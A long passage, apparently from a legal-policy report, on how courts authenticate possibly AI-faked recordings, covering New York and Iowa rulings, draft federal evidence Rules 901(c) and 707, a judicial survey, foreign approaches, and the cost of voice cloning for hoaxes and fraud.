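Judge Singas, who wrote the other dissent, wrote that B.W. would have needed to fake faces, bodies, voices and objects convincingly enough that several courts saw no cuts or jumps in the timestamps. Police had found objects from the abuse scenes in the boyfriend's locked bedroom, which had no camera. In one video, the girl rubbed her arm and the boyfriend seemed to ask if that was where she "got her shot." The video was dated shortly after she had received two vaccinations.

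The judges also disagreed about what software could do at the time. Wilson cited news stories to show that free deepfake tools were widely available by 2017. Singas cited research surveys from 2020 and 2022, which described tools that could change a person's appearance in footage of a real event. Programs that generated a whole video could still produce only tiny or poor-quality pictures in 2022. Singas's argument is stronger, because the early tools mostly swapped faces, which would not have produced the right couch, the right objects and two people's voices in the same scene.

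In one video, the mother left the room a few minutes before the abuse seemed to begin. Even if the abuse was real, selective cutting or a changed timestamp could have affected what that clip proved about her knowledge. The visible evidence was against this kind of tampering, as it was against a complete forgery, but this kind is a more realistic worry, and a forensic examination could have addressed it.

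The county had done little to settle these doubts. Police had seized the boyfriend's computers and cameras, but the county offered no evidence from them. Wilson noted that it had apparently not tried to get testimony or a sworn statement from B.W., who had talked to the FBI without a cooperation agreement. Singas thought no competent lawyer would let him testify, since he would be admitting crimes. She also pointed out that an abuser will not vouch for a video of his own abuse. The only people left to authenticate it could be the victim, whom even the majority did not want to force to testify, or an expert, whom a local child-protection agency may not be able to afford.

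The same problem could affect an innocent defendant who offers a video as an alibi. Singas asked whether, if prosecutors call the video a deepfake, the defendant must pay for an expert or give up his right not to testify so that he can vouch for it himself. The majority did not require an expert in every case, but it gave trial judges little guidance on when other evidence would be enough.

Nobody can now fix the inadequate proof of authenticity by testing the exhibits, because the Family Court ordered them destroyed in August 2024, a month after the mother asked for leave to appeal. The Court of Appeals dismissed the case against her, and the majority criticized the destruction. By then the daughter was an adult, but her younger brother was still in foster care.

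In *A new wrinkle in video authentication in New York*, retired judge Dollinger (2026) says the court appears to have created a new rule. Defense lawyers quoted in *In Deepfake Era, NY High Court Probes Evidence Standards* (Daley, 2026) called the decision a "clarion call" for verification. The decision can also be read more narrowly, because most of the majority's reasoning concerns *Patterson* and the missing witnesses, and the decision would largely stand without the remark about deepfakes. Trial judges may still find that remark the easiest part to apply.

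### The opposite result in Iowa

Eight months later, the Iowa Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognized her bedroom, clothes and body, and identified Max Amyda by a distinctive tattoo on his hand. Police never recovered the device that made the video and could not establish the file's history.

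Amyda's lawyer argued that prosecutors needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. He also relied on Iowa's best-evidence rule, which allows a copy of a recording unless there is a genuine question about the original's authenticity. He cited well-known deepfakes but had no evidence that anyone had tampered with this video. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) reports that the court rejected both arguments. It held that the woman's testimony about what she recognized was enough for a jury to find the video authentic, and that speculation about AI did not raise a genuine question about the original. The decision was unanimous, according to On Brief, a blog about Iowa appeals.

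The history of the video in *Amyda* was, if anything, less complete than in *M.S.*, where investigators had an account of where the files came from. Part of the difference is legal. In Iowa, the test is whether a reasonable juror could find a recording authentic, while the New York majority required proof of reliability of the kinds listed in *Patterson*. The witnesses also differed. The woman in Iowa had been asleep and could not describe the abuse, but she could tell the jury about her own room and body, and the defense could cross-examine her. In New York, a police investigator described a home he had visited during a search.

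Courts elsewhere have mostly agreed with Iowa. Maryland's highest court discussed deepfakes in *Mooney v. State* (2024) and held that the party offering the evidence "need not rule out all possibilities that are inconsistent with authenticity." A Colorado appeals court had already refused to impose stricter rules on recordings that nobody plausibly claimed had been altered.

Still, the New York majority was right that a fabricator can keep the real room and change only the people. A match between a video and a room is therefore stronger evidence when the suspected forger had no pictures of that room. B.W. had watched the family's living room for a long time, so the couch and lamp prove little. The objects from the locked bedroom prove much more, because he could have copied them only if someone had carried them past the living-room camera. In *Amyda*, the forger would have needed images of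 the woman's bedroom, clothes and tattoo, which a former partner might have but a stranger probably would not. A judge doesn't need an expert to ask who had access to these details, and the answer may help more than a general debate about what AI can do.

After losing the argument over admission, Amyda repeated to the jury his claim that the video was fake. He offered no evidence, and the jury convicted him. The state court of appeals had treated whether the video was fake as a question of weight, meaning how much the jury should believe it, rather than whether the jury could see it. One doubtful juror can be enough to prevent a verdict in a criminal trial, so a defendant may gain from the liar's dividend even after a judge has rejected his claim.

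### When the authorities call real footage fake

Police and prosecutors, like defendants, can wrongly call recordings fake. In one case, they accused Raffaella Spone of doctoring images of teenage cheerleaders, but the images turned out to be real.

The authentication requirement would have done little to protect Spone at trial. When prosecutors call a video a forgery, they need only enough evidence for a jury to find that it is the video the defendant sent, not that the scene in it happened, and Spone had sent anonymous messages about the girls. The burden of proof would have protected her, because prosecutors would have had to convince a jury beyond a reasonable doubt that she had doctored the images. By then, she would already have spent months publicly accused of a crime that had not happened.

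## Proposals to change the rules of evidence

The New York judges who excluded the videos in *Matter of M.S.* and the Iowa judges who admitted one in *State v. Amyda* had no rule written for deepfakes, and federal judges have none either. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules has worked on one since 2023 but has not yet proposed it. Its draft, Rule 901(c), would keep the present low standard for most recordings and raise it only when the opposing party produces actual evidence that AI made the recording.

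### What draft Rule 901(c) would require

Capra, the reporter for the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, set out the current version of the proposal in his April 2026 memo to the committee. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated all or part of an item would first have to present "evidence sufficient to support a finding of fabrication." The judge would ask whether a reasonable person could find the item fake. Capra wrote in an earlier article that a bare objection such as "deepfakes are easy to do" would be "a nonevent."

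If the opponent makes that showing, the proponent must persuade the judge that the item is more likely than not authentic. According to the draft's explanatory note, the usual ways of authenticating a recording, such as calling a witness who recognizes the voice, would not normally be enough at this point. The same two steps would apply to items that courts now accept without a witness, such as newspapers.

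The opponent could still offer the jury evidence that an admitted recording is fake, much as a defendant can tell jurors that police coerced a confession the judge has allowed. For opponents who have no evidence, the note relies on judges' existing powers, including the power to stop lawyers from making baseless accusations. It cites *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), in which a federal court in New York overturned a judgment for the defendant after defense counsel argued without basis that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured."

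The April version added a notice requirement and a definition to the rule's text. A party who plans to present evidence of fabrication would have to give reasonable notice before trial, unless the judge orders otherwise. Capra left out a fixed deadline because a party may first see a suspicious video during the trial, when the other side uses it to discredit a witness. In May the committee agreed on shorter wording that would also require notice to co-defendants, and decided that the notice need not be in writing.

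The definition describes generative AI as a computer system that "emulates the structure and characteristics of input data" to create synthetic content. Capra took the definition from a 2023 executive order that President Trump has since revoked. One committee member said he could not tell what the definition covered.

If the rule covered only generative AI, a recording forged by cutting and rearranging genuine speech by hand would have to meet only the present low standard, even if the opponent had excellent evidence of the forgery. Capra defends the limit because he thinks older kinds of forgery are easier to detect, and he worries that a broader rule would disturb settled law on evidence from social media. But an opponent often can't know which tool a forger used, as in Melissa Sims's case. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee, raised the possibility of covering every kind of fakery,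 which would also remove the need to define generative AI. That seems fairer to people harmed by fakes, although it would bring routine disputes over signatures and posts under the higher standard.

### One recording under both rules

Suppose a woman sues her former employer in federal court, claiming it fired her for reporting fraud. She offers a recording of a phone call in which her manager seems to threaten her. The manager says the call never happened, but a colleague who worked with him for years testifies that the voice is the manager's.

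Under the present rule, the colleague's testimony is enough for the jury to hear the recording, even if the judge thinks the recording is probably fake. Whether the jury heard it under the draft rule would depend on what other evidence each side could offer.

| What the manager offers | What the employee offers besides her colleague | Present rule | Draft Rule 901(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that it is a deepfake | Nothing | Jury hears it | Jury hears it |
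| Phone records with no such call, and proof that she had paid for a voice-cloning service | Nothing | Jury hears it | Judge probably excludes it |
| The same records and proof | Her original phone, with the recording and a matching log of an internet call | Jury hears it | Jury probably hears it |
| An expert's finding that someone spliced genuine speech by hand | Nothing | Jury hears it | Jury hears it, because no generative AI was involved |
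| A sworn statement that he never said it | Nothing | Jury hears it | Uncertain |

In the second row, suppose the phone records and the subscription lead the judge to think the recording is twice as likely to be a clone as to be genuine, so the odds that it is genuine are 1 to 2. If the colleague's recognition of the voice multiplies those odds by the factor of 1.2 calculated earlier, they become 1.2 to 2, a probability of about 38%. That is below the preponderance standard, so the judge should keep the recording from the jury.

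The last row may matter most in practice. At the May meeting, Furman suggested that a defendant might shift the burden fairly easily, for example by swearing that he was not the person in a video. Capra answered that the judge would still have to find such evidence sufficient, and that a simple claim of fakery would not be enough. The draft does not settle whether a sworn denial is sufficient. Accepting one could let almost anyone willing to risk perjury force the other side to prove that a recording is genuine, but requiring more might keep an innocent person with no phone records and no money for an expert from ever reaching the second step.

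The uncertainty also makes it unclear how much the draft would have changed past cases. Capra told the committee that it would have changed the result in *Burnley v. Valentin*, where a federal court accepted a recording because a witness knew the defendant's voice. But he described no evidence of fabrication beyond the defendant's denial. Unless that denial was enough, the court would still have accepted the recording under the draft.

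The choice of rule matters less when there is no jury. In most family cases, one judge decides both whether to admit a recording and how much weight to give it. That judge will already have heard a vivid recording before excluding it, and can also admit a recording but give it no weight.

### Rule 707 and acknowledged machine output

The committee's draft Rule 707, which lawyers sometimes confuse with its draft Rule 901(c), deals with results that everyone agrees came from a machine, such as a facial recognition match. The issue is whether the program is reliable. Rule 702 already requires the judge to examine the method when an expert witness relies on such a program, but not when the result is reported by a witness who only ran it.

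*Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a revised proposal. The proponent would have to show that the system's result is based on sufficient data and reliable methods, and that the system applied those methods reliably to the case. This would ordinarily require an expert, though in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

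The committee had published an earlier version in August 2025. Of the 59 written comments received by the deadline, 3 supported it without reservation, 27 wanted changes and 27 opposed it. Many objected that the term "machine-generated" covered too much, and the revision replaced it with "artificial intelligence."

Both drafts could apply in the same case. If the manager wanted to show jurors a detector's score of "86% fake," the score would be machine output, and Rule 707 would normally require an expert to defend it. But judges are generally not bound by the evidence rules when they decide whether to admit something, so the manager could probably show the score to the judge alone at the first step of Rule 901(c). A judge who did not know about base rates could then mistake a weak score for strong evidence of fabrication.

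### What 931 judges reported

The Federal Judicial Center's January 2026 survey, which uncovered *Hernandez*, went to federal trial judges, including magistrate and bankruptcy judges. Its results appear in a memo to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules. The center received 931 responses, a rate of 45%. Only 15 of the 929 judges who answered the main question said a litigant had challenged a video, photograph or audio recording as a deepfake. Ten of them reported one challenge in 2024 and 2025, one reported two, and four reported three or four. That makes roughly 24 to 28 challenges, mostly in civil cases.

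Some of these cases were not really about deepfakes. One judge pointed to a dispute over whether a party could show a zoomed-in clip of video that the court had already admitted. In another case, the expert report challenging a video arrived too late, so the ruling offers little guidance on how to judge such a challenge.

The survey counted challenges to evidence rather than fakes. It would have missed a fake that nobody questioned or that only the judge noticed, as in *Mendones*, and it would have included a genuine recording that someone falsely called a deepfake. The survey also left out state courts, which hear most family disputes and where Furman thought the problem might appear first. Erica Yew, the California judge, has said she knows of no central place where courts can report fabricated evidence. She believes such evidence is much more common than public reports suggest, but the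 survey's data cannot show whether she is right.

Among judges who had not faced a challenge, 55% wanted the rules amended, compared with 5 of the 15 who had. The second group is too small to show that experience makes judges less worried. If each of the 15 had a 55% chance of favoring an amendment, 5 or fewer would do so about 8% of the time.

The answers about the opponent's first step are more useful. Of the judges without experience, 82% said they would require some initial showing before looking further. But of the 17 judges who described what they had done, only 8 had required one. (Two of the 17 had skipped the main question.) Judges also disagreed about what the showing should be. Of the 679 who explained what they would want, 42% asked for some minimal evidence, 35% would accept an argument for suspecting a fake, and 3% wanted an expert. A litigant's chances may therefore depend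 on which judge hears the case, and a uniform rule could fix that even if deepfakes remain rare.

### The dispute over whether to act

Capra mainly supports an amendment because the present standard stays low even after an opponent has produced good evidence of a fake. He also argues that judges will learn to recognize fakes because they see many cases, while most jurors see one. That is doubtful, since legal training did not help participants in the Florida State University experiment. Judges also rarely find out whether a disputed recording was genuine, so they have little chance to learn from mistakes. Their better advantage is that they can examine phone records and a file's history before the jury hears a persuasive voice.

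Furman thinks AI fakes differ from older forgeries because they are easy to make and hard to detect, and because jurors struggle to disregard a recording of someone doing something. Public commenters on Rule 707, including the Innocence Project and Melissa Sims (apparently the Florida nurse), also urged the committee to act on deepfakes. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, warned that someone could alter surveillance footage to place an innocent person at a crime scene.

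The Justice Department opposed publishing the draft. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, said that courts had handled edited photographs for years under the existing rules. She predicted that the new rule would encourage claims of fakery, delay trials and force prosecutors to routinely hire experts. She also asked how anyone could make the initial showing if the best fakes are undetectable. Capra conceded the difficulty but pointed to clues outside the recording, such as which device it came from and whether it is stored with other genuine files. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, by contrast, favored exploring standards similar to the draft.

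Committee members were also divided over whether to publish the draft. One stressed that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime and preferred to wait for real examples. The threat of prosecution may deter a lawyer more than an angry former spouse. René Valladares, the committee's federal public defender, wanted to publish the draft before the problem grew.

The draft could also hurt defendants. If prosecutors produced evidence that an alibi video was fake, the defendant would have to persuade the judge that it was genuine. He might have to testify to vouch for it, a problem Judge Singas raised. The rule could therefore keep out some genuine alibi evidence.

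Edward Cheng, a law professor, objects to any special rule. In an essay that Capra excerpts for the committee, Cheng argues that people trusted recordings because forging them was difficult. If forgery becomes easy, he expects jurors to stop trusting recordings on their own and ask whether they trust the witness who supplied them. He compares the problem to eyewitness identification, which jurors tend to overrate. Courts mostly address that overrating through cross-examination, expert testimony and occasional jury instructions.

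Capra replies that many jurors would be fooled before public opinion caught up. He also asks why courts should stop trying to tell genuine videos from fake ones just because people doubt both. The listening game that Müller and Choong studied gives this second point some support, since players who had grown more suspicious of real voices were no better at spotting fakes. Cheng's comparison is not very reassuring either, since mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to many of the convictions that DNA tests later overturned. But Cheng is right that a court can usually learn more from a recording's source than from its appearance, and judges can ask about the source without a new rule.

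Maura Grossman, a lawyer and computer scientist, and Paul Grimm, a retired federal judge, have proposed a different second step. In *Judicial Approaches to Acknowledged and Unacknowledged AI Generated Evidence* (2025), they expect deepfakes to reach the courts and cause judges and juries real difficulty. Their proposed rule appears in *The End of Reality* (2025), an article from NAPCO, an association of court leaders. Once the opponent shows that a jury could reasonably find the item altered or fabricated by AI, the proponent would have to show that its value as proof outweighs its prejudicial effect on the opponent. This test is much stricter than the existing Rule 403, under which a judge excludes evidence only if the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value.

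The balancing test would also be harder to apply. In the employee's case, the more damning the manager's words are, the more the recording proves if it is real and the more harm it does if it is fake. The judge would have to weigh one against the other without being told how likely it must be that the recording is genuine. The committee's draft addresses that likelihood directly. The balancing test would, however, let a judge admit a doubtful but harmless exhibit and exclude only those most likely to sway a jury unfairly.

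Rebecca Delfino, a law professor whose advice persuaded the committee to limit its draft to generative AI, has proposed going further by having the judge, not the jury, decide whether a disputed recording is authentic. This would have stopped Max Amyda's lawyer from telling jurors, without evidence, that the video was fake. But if a judge wrongly accepted a fake, the defendant would lose the chance to convince the jury.

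Disputes over authenticity cost money under all of these proposals, and Delfino (2025), in *Deepfake Evidence Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities*, warns that they may make the courts less equal. Under the committee's draft, the opponent would pay first, because they need evidence of fabrication, and then the proponent would pay. A tenant might be unable to afford either role.

### Where the federal draft stands

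To change the federal evidence rules, the advisory committee sends a draft to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure, usually called the Standing Committee, which can release it for public comment. The final version then needs approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court, and Congress can still block it.

Rule 901(c) has not yet reached public comment. In 2025 the advisory committee chose to keep it ready in case problems arose, according to UIC Law Library's *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*. On May 7, 2026, members debated it again and disagreed so much that Furman proposed a conference with technical experts and trial lawyers in the fall. In its report ten days later, the committee said an amendment was not warranted "at least for now," because few courts had faced the issue. Furman also cited the survey's 15 judges. Capra had argued for publishing the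 draft because the process was slow and the committee could withdraw the draft a year later if deepfakes remained rare.

The Standing Committee received Rule 901(c) and Rule 707 as information in June and did not vote on either, according to the Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure's *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026). It approved for public comment a change to Rule 104 that would make the preponderance standard the default when a judge decides whether evidence is admissible. The change probably would not affect recordings, because the default applies only where the rules do not provide otherwise, and Rule 901(a) has its own lower standard for authentication.

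The advisory committee scheduled its next meeting for October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Committee Schedules Another Meeting on Evidence Rules*. The advocacy group Lawyers for Civil Justice used its *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* to propose questions for the symposium planned for that month. The group wanted the experts to consider whether a jury can properly test AI evidence when no expert is available for cross-examination.

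IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported on October 16 that OpenAI and Meta, which both make generative AI, had warned that deepfakes could challenge American courts. If OpenAI is right, both sides of the committee's debate can use its warning. Undetectable fakes make the present low standard look more dangerous, but they also make it harder for an honest opponent to take the first step under the draft.

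Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project, and cited concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the difficulty of defining AI. The Standing Committee next meets on January 5, 2027. Even if the draft had gone out for comment in the summer of 2026, it could not have taken effect before December 2028. Furman acknowledged in May that waiting for the conference would add another year, which makes December 2029 the earliest likely date.

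### State and foreign approaches

Louisiana acted sooner. A law that took effect in August 2025 amended the state's Code of Civil Procedure to require lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify that evidence is authentic before they offer it. Lawyers can be punished for not disclosing that an item was false or artificially manipulated if they knew or should have known that it was. Unlike the federal draft, the law applies before anyone objects and is not limited to AI.

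The law is aimed mainly at lawyers who trust their clients too readily. Heaton and colleagues know of no confirmed case in which a lawyer knowingly submitted AI-generated evidence. A Louisiana lawyer whose client brings in a threatening voicemail now has a good reason to ask for the phone as well. But the duty would not have covered the plaintiffs in *Mendones*, who represented themselves. People without lawyers are also common in family and housing disputes, where a homemade fake might be tempting.

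In California, the legislature passed a bill that would have told the state's Judicial Council to study AI's effect on evidence and develop any court rules that were needed. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. A bill introduced in the New York Assembly the same year would exclude evidence created by AI unless independent evidence substantially supports it and the proponent shows that the AI was reliable. This fits acknowledged machine output better than deepfakes, because someone who offers a fake as genuine will not admit that AI created it. For a disputed video, New York's trial judges have the more demanding guidance of *Matter of M.S.*

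Canada's standard for electronic documents is close to the current American one. Under section 31.1 of the Canada Evidence Act, the party offering a document needs evidence "capable of supporting" a finding that it is genuine. The act also requires proof that the computer system holding the document was reliable, but courts presume this in several common situations, such as when the opposing party stored it. This second requirement would do little against a cloned voice saved to a working phone, because a reliable system can store a fake.

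German civil courts rely much less on rules about which evidence to admit. Under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, professional judges weigh all the evidence freely and must explain what convinced them. Because there is no jury to shield, a judge can hear a doubtful recording, appoint an expert and then give the recording no weight. German law also treats a private electronic document as authentic if it has a qualified electronic signature, which ties it to an identified person, unless facts raise serious doubt that this person made the declaration. An ordinary voicemail has no such signature, so the judge still has to decide whom to believe.

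### Arrest and bail

Most of these measures would come too late for someone arrested over a fake. Rule 901(c), like the current authentication rules, would not apply to grand juries, arrest warrants or bail hearings. It therefore would not have prevented the indictment in *Hernandez*, where an informant supplied false recordings. Louisiana's law governs lawyers in civil cases. In Canada, a judge deciding on bail may rely on any evidence the judge considers "credible or trustworthy," so the judge may question a recording but does not have to.

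Germany comes closer to addressing the problem at this stage. A judge may order pretrial detention only if there is a strong suspicion that the person committed the crime and a further ground, such as a risk of flight. The law also requires prosecutors to investigate facts that could clear a suspect. If a suspect denies sending an incriminating message, this duty gives prosecutors a reason to examine the accuser's phone, though it doesn't guarantee that they will do so before an arrest.

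American judges can question AI evidence without waiting for a new rule. The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published two bench cards, which are short guides for use during a hearing. According to Thomson Reuters, the cards separate AI evidence that a party discloses from AI evidence that someone passes off as genuine. For suspected fakes, the advice is to ask where the item came from, who had access to it, whether anyone altered it and what other evidence supports it.

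A judge could take a few minutes to put those questions to a prosecutor at a bail hearing or to an applicant for a temporary protective order. But the cards do not require anyone to ask them, and they are no help until a case reaches a judge. An officer deciding on the spot whether to arrest someone over a screenshot follows police training and department policy, which none of these proposals would change.

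## Whether cheaper generation makes the threat to justice larger

Officers who have to decide on the spot whether to believe a screenshot could probably manage if fakes stayed rare. Many people expect fakes to become common because software has made them so cheap. Their argument has four premises:

1. Convincing fakes have become cheap and easy to make.
2. Lower cost brings more attempts.
3. Officials' checks let a meaningful share of fakes through.
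4. Checking does not get cheaper at the same pace.

The number of successful fakes is the number of attempts multiplied by the share that get past checks. If attempts triple while better checks halve that share, successes still rise by half. But if cheap tools bring few extra attempts, or officials catch nearly every fake, the price of making one matters much less.

### What a fake costs

In March 2025, Consumer Reports, a nonprofit that evaluates products, published a test in which it tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio with six commercial services. According to *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, Brookman's (2025) testimony to a Senate subcommittee, it easily succeeded with ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo, which only asked users to confirm that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript and Resemble AI tried to make the speaker take part, but NBC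 Miami reported that the testers got around Resemble's check. ElevenLabs charged $5 and Resemble $1, and the other four services were free.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), which the advocacy group sent to federal and state regulators, alleges that one of these services, Speechify, still had weak safeguards in mid-2026. The group's testers opened accounts with only an email address, and Speechify did not verify that a speaker had consented. It also read out obvious scam scripts, including one in which a terrified grandchild begs for bail money. These allegations match what Consumer Reports found a year earlier.

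However, the price of Speechify's cloning had apparently risen, from nothing in the 2025 test to at least $19 a month in 2026. The complaint alleges that the company bills a full year at once, which would be $228. A fabricator can avoid this charge by downloading a free model such as Qwen's, although running it takes more skill than using a website.

Cheap AI voices are also convincing enough to use in a phone call. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants heard 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls and did worse than chance at telling human voices from AI ones, often mistaking each for the other. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* found that listeners rated some AI voices as more trustworthy than human ones. That result may not apply to ordinary calls, because the researchers had removed breaths and other noises from the human recordings.

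A fabricator can also speak in someone else's voice during a live call. Researchers at the security firm NCC Group found in 2025 that the necessary tools were accessible to people with "even limited technical and financial means." Senator Maggie Hassan quoted them in letters to four voice companies, which the Joint Economic Committee of Congress published (2026).

The newest development is the voice agent, software that can hold a spoken conversation without anyone typing or speaking the caller's part. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested 14 of these systems as customer service agents for an electricity company. A call cost between 5 and 63 cents, excluding telephone service and hosting, and the median reply took between 1.6 and 5.3 seconds. Alan Filion made 375 hoax calls and charged $75 to close one school. At 20 cents each, all 375 calls would have cost $75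 in total.

The agents correctly completed only 17% to 45% of the calls. These rates are of little use for judging hoaxes, because many of the failures involved changes to a customer's account. The customers' side of the calls is more relevant, since AI played that role too. One of Google's Gemini models took on an identity, a set of private facts and a calm or angry mood. Meyer and colleagues discarded 305 of the 4,200 calls, about 7%, because this AI customer had strayed from its instructions, for example by skipping a request or hanging up early.

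A hoaxer could tolerate that failure rate. But answering a dispatcher's questions about a building is harder than complaining about a bill. The sound of a television behind the customer cut the agents' success rate from 39% to 9%, so background speech might also confuse an AI caller. A company that provides the agent may refuse such a call or keep a record of it.

Good evidence therefore supports the claim that convincing fake voices are cheap and easy to make. Convincing fake text messages were already cheap and easy to make long before generative AI.

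### Whether lower cost brings more attempts

Cost matters most to people who make many attempts for profit. Brookman cites research in which AI cut the cost of a personalized scam email from $4.60 to 12 cents. A scammer who makes an average of 50 cents per email would lose money at the old cost but profit at the new one. Someone who wants to frame a former partner usually makes only a few attempts, out of anger, so saving a few dollars is unlikely to affect the decision. A seller of hoax calls falls somewhere in between, because automation would let him take more orders.

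Ease may matter more than price in personal disputes. When a fake takes only a minute to make, some people will make one while they are still angry who would have calmed down if it took longer.

Diaz (2026) reported for NPR, in *Swatters are using AI voices to deceive 911 dispatchers*, that swatters increasingly use synthetic voices and sound effects. APCO International, an association for emergency communications staff, lists synthetic audio among swatters' methods, along with false caller IDs and internet phone services. However, greater use of synthetic voices does not necessarily mean more hoax calls, because swatters may be using them in place of their own voices.

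Fraud figures are larger but less relevant. The FBI put losses to AI-related scams at $893 million in 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee's *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation* (2026). The Consumer Federation of America cites Federal Trade Commission data showing that reported losses to all impostor scams reached $3.5 billion that year, nearly three times the 2020 level. Many of the impostor scams involved no AI, and framing someone, unlike fraud, usually brings in no money.

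Scams for money can still end in a police search. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615* describes a call on July 17, 2026, to a resident of Boone County, Missouri. The phone displayed the name and number of the resident's daughter, a voice like hers said that someone had kidnapped her at gunpoint, and a second voice demanded a ransom. Police found the daughter safe in Jefferson City, unaware of the call. Local authorities said AI produced the voice, and the entry mentions no recording or arrest.

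Official counts miss many cases. Jake Becchina, a Kansas City police spokesman, told Axios (*AI scams create new risks for police*, 2025) that any of the phone scams his department sees could involve AI, but that no victim had reported knowing it did. Dispatchers also have trouble telling whether a call involves AI. The Week called the FBI's early tally of about 550 swatting attempts, with or without AI, a likely "vast undercount."

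Under-reporting hides the number of cases, but it is not evidence that the number is growing. If victims always reported the same share of cases, a rise in reports would mean a rise in attempts. But news about AI makes people more likely to suspect it, so reports of AI fakes could rise even if the number of fakes did not. Lower costs plausibly lead to more attempts at hoax calls and scams, but there is hardly any direct evidence that they lead to more attempts to use fakes in criminal accusations and lawsuits.

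### The risk of punishment

Besides paying for a tool, a fabricator risks criminal penalties. Federal law allows up to five years in prison for each interstate threat, the offense Filion admitted. A separate federal hoax law allows up to five years for false reports of certain crimes, including bombings, up to 20 if someone suffers serious injury, and up to life if someone dies. States have their own penalties. In Warren, Michigan, where police reported a surge of swatting calls in March 2026, callers face felony charges and may have to pay restitution, according to *Recent String of Swatting Calls Creates 'a Severe Threat to Public Safety'* (2026). None of these penalties depends on whether the caller used AI.

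Some states have added laws against digital forgery, including Pennsylvania and Washington State, whose 2025 laws the Consumer Federation of America cites in its complaint. Pennsylvania's allows up to five years in prison for forging a person's likeness to defraud or injure someone, and up to seven in some fraud cases. Washington's allows up to 364 days in jail. Such laws fill the kind of legal gap that kept Dazhon Darien's sentence short in the Pikesville case. But they protect the likeness of real people, so they would cover a threat made in a real person's cloned voice, not one from an invented caller, and probably not a faked screenshot of typed words.

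Prosecutors can win cases over AI impersonation. In November 2026, a federal judge sent a Florida man to prison for using cloning software to pose as a popular streamer and take about $260,000 from the creators of a cryptocurrency (Phillips, 2026, *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*). Investigators can trace stolen money, but someone who frames a neighbor may not receive any money.

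A heavy penalty can also have little effect in practice. Barrington and colleagues describe the 2024 robocall in which a clone of President Biden's voice told New Hampshire Democrats not to vote in the primary. A magician made the audio for $150. Steven Kramer, the political consultant behind the call, received a $6 million federal fine and faced two dozen criminal charges, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

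The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence. That chance is hard to estimate for fabricators. Detectives in the Riverview case found the girl behind the fake post within a day. Filion made calls for about 17 months before his arrest. Police in Wales began investigating Callum Dare after an FBI alert in 2019, and SC Media's *Man sentenced for role in swatting attacks* (2026) reported his prison sentence in July 2026. Dare had encouraged and helped other swatters through a website for harassers, but had not made the calls himself.

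Filion's 48-month prison sentence works out to less than four days for each of his calls. Judges do not calculate sentences that way, but someone thinking of selling hoax calls might. Teenagers, who appear in several of these cases, may not consider the likely punishment before they act.

Investigators mostly catch people through accounts, payments and boasts, so a synthetic voice protects a caller less than one might expect. Darien's paid subscription to a cloning website was among the best evidence against him. This supports Consumer Reports' recommendation that voice services collect credit card details so that police can trace a clone to a customer. Hassan asked ElevenLabs by letter how many users it had banned for scams and when it reports them to the police. A model running on a private computer creates no payment record, so collecting card details mainly helps catch people who choose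 an online service for convenience, which may well include most people who fabricate something in anger.

### Which decisions let fakes through

Nobody knows what share of fakes go undetected, because a fake that fools everyone is never counted. But the cases described so far show which decisions are vulnerable.

| Decision | Usual time | A fake that worked | A fake that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
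| Sending police | Minutes | Filion's calls | The Wenatchee call |
| Removing an employee | Hours or days | The Pikesville clip | None |
| Arrest | Minutes to days | Ian Diaz's messages, and perhaps the text in the Sims case | The Riverview screenshot |
| Temporary protective order | A day or two | None | None |
| Indictment | Days to months | The recording in *Hernandez* | None |
| Civil judgment | Months or years | None | The *Mendones* videos |
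| Criminal conviction | Months or years | None | None |

Diaz used no AI, and nobody has shown that the fabricators in the Sims case or *Hernandez* did.

Emergency dispatch lets most fake calls through by design. APCO International describes a "no fail environment" in which a report of violent crime demands immediate action. More fake calls would therefore lead almost directly to more armed responses.

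A trial allows more time to check evidence and requires more proof. But most criminal convictions in the United States come from guilty pleas, so few defendants get that scrutiny. When a defendant pleads guilty, the evidence has had only the checks that police and prosecutors chose to make.

Arrests and temporary orders are harder to assess. Both require little proof, but a few minutes of checking can expose a crude fake. The share of fakes that get through probably depends more on the habits of the police department or judge than on the quality of the software. Officials therefore let a meaningful share of fakes through when making urgent decisions, but it is unproven that they do so in final judgments.

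### The cost of checking

Some checks have become faster. Detection software takes a fraction of a second, but a person has to follow up each flag, and when fakes are rare most flags may be wrong. Opening a conversation on the accuser's phone takes an officer a few minutes, as it did before generative AI. A full examination of a phone, a request to a carrier and expert testimony take hours of skilled work or weeks of waiting, and cheaper voice generators do not reduce that time.

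Delays can build up quickly when a laboratory receives more devices than it can examine. Suppose a police laboratory can examine 20 devices a month and receives 20. Then more people submit suspicious messages, or dispute genuine ones, and the laboratory receives 25 a month. The backlog grows by 5 devices a month. After a year it reaches 60, and a newly arrived device will wait three months. After two years the backlog is 120 and the wait is six months.

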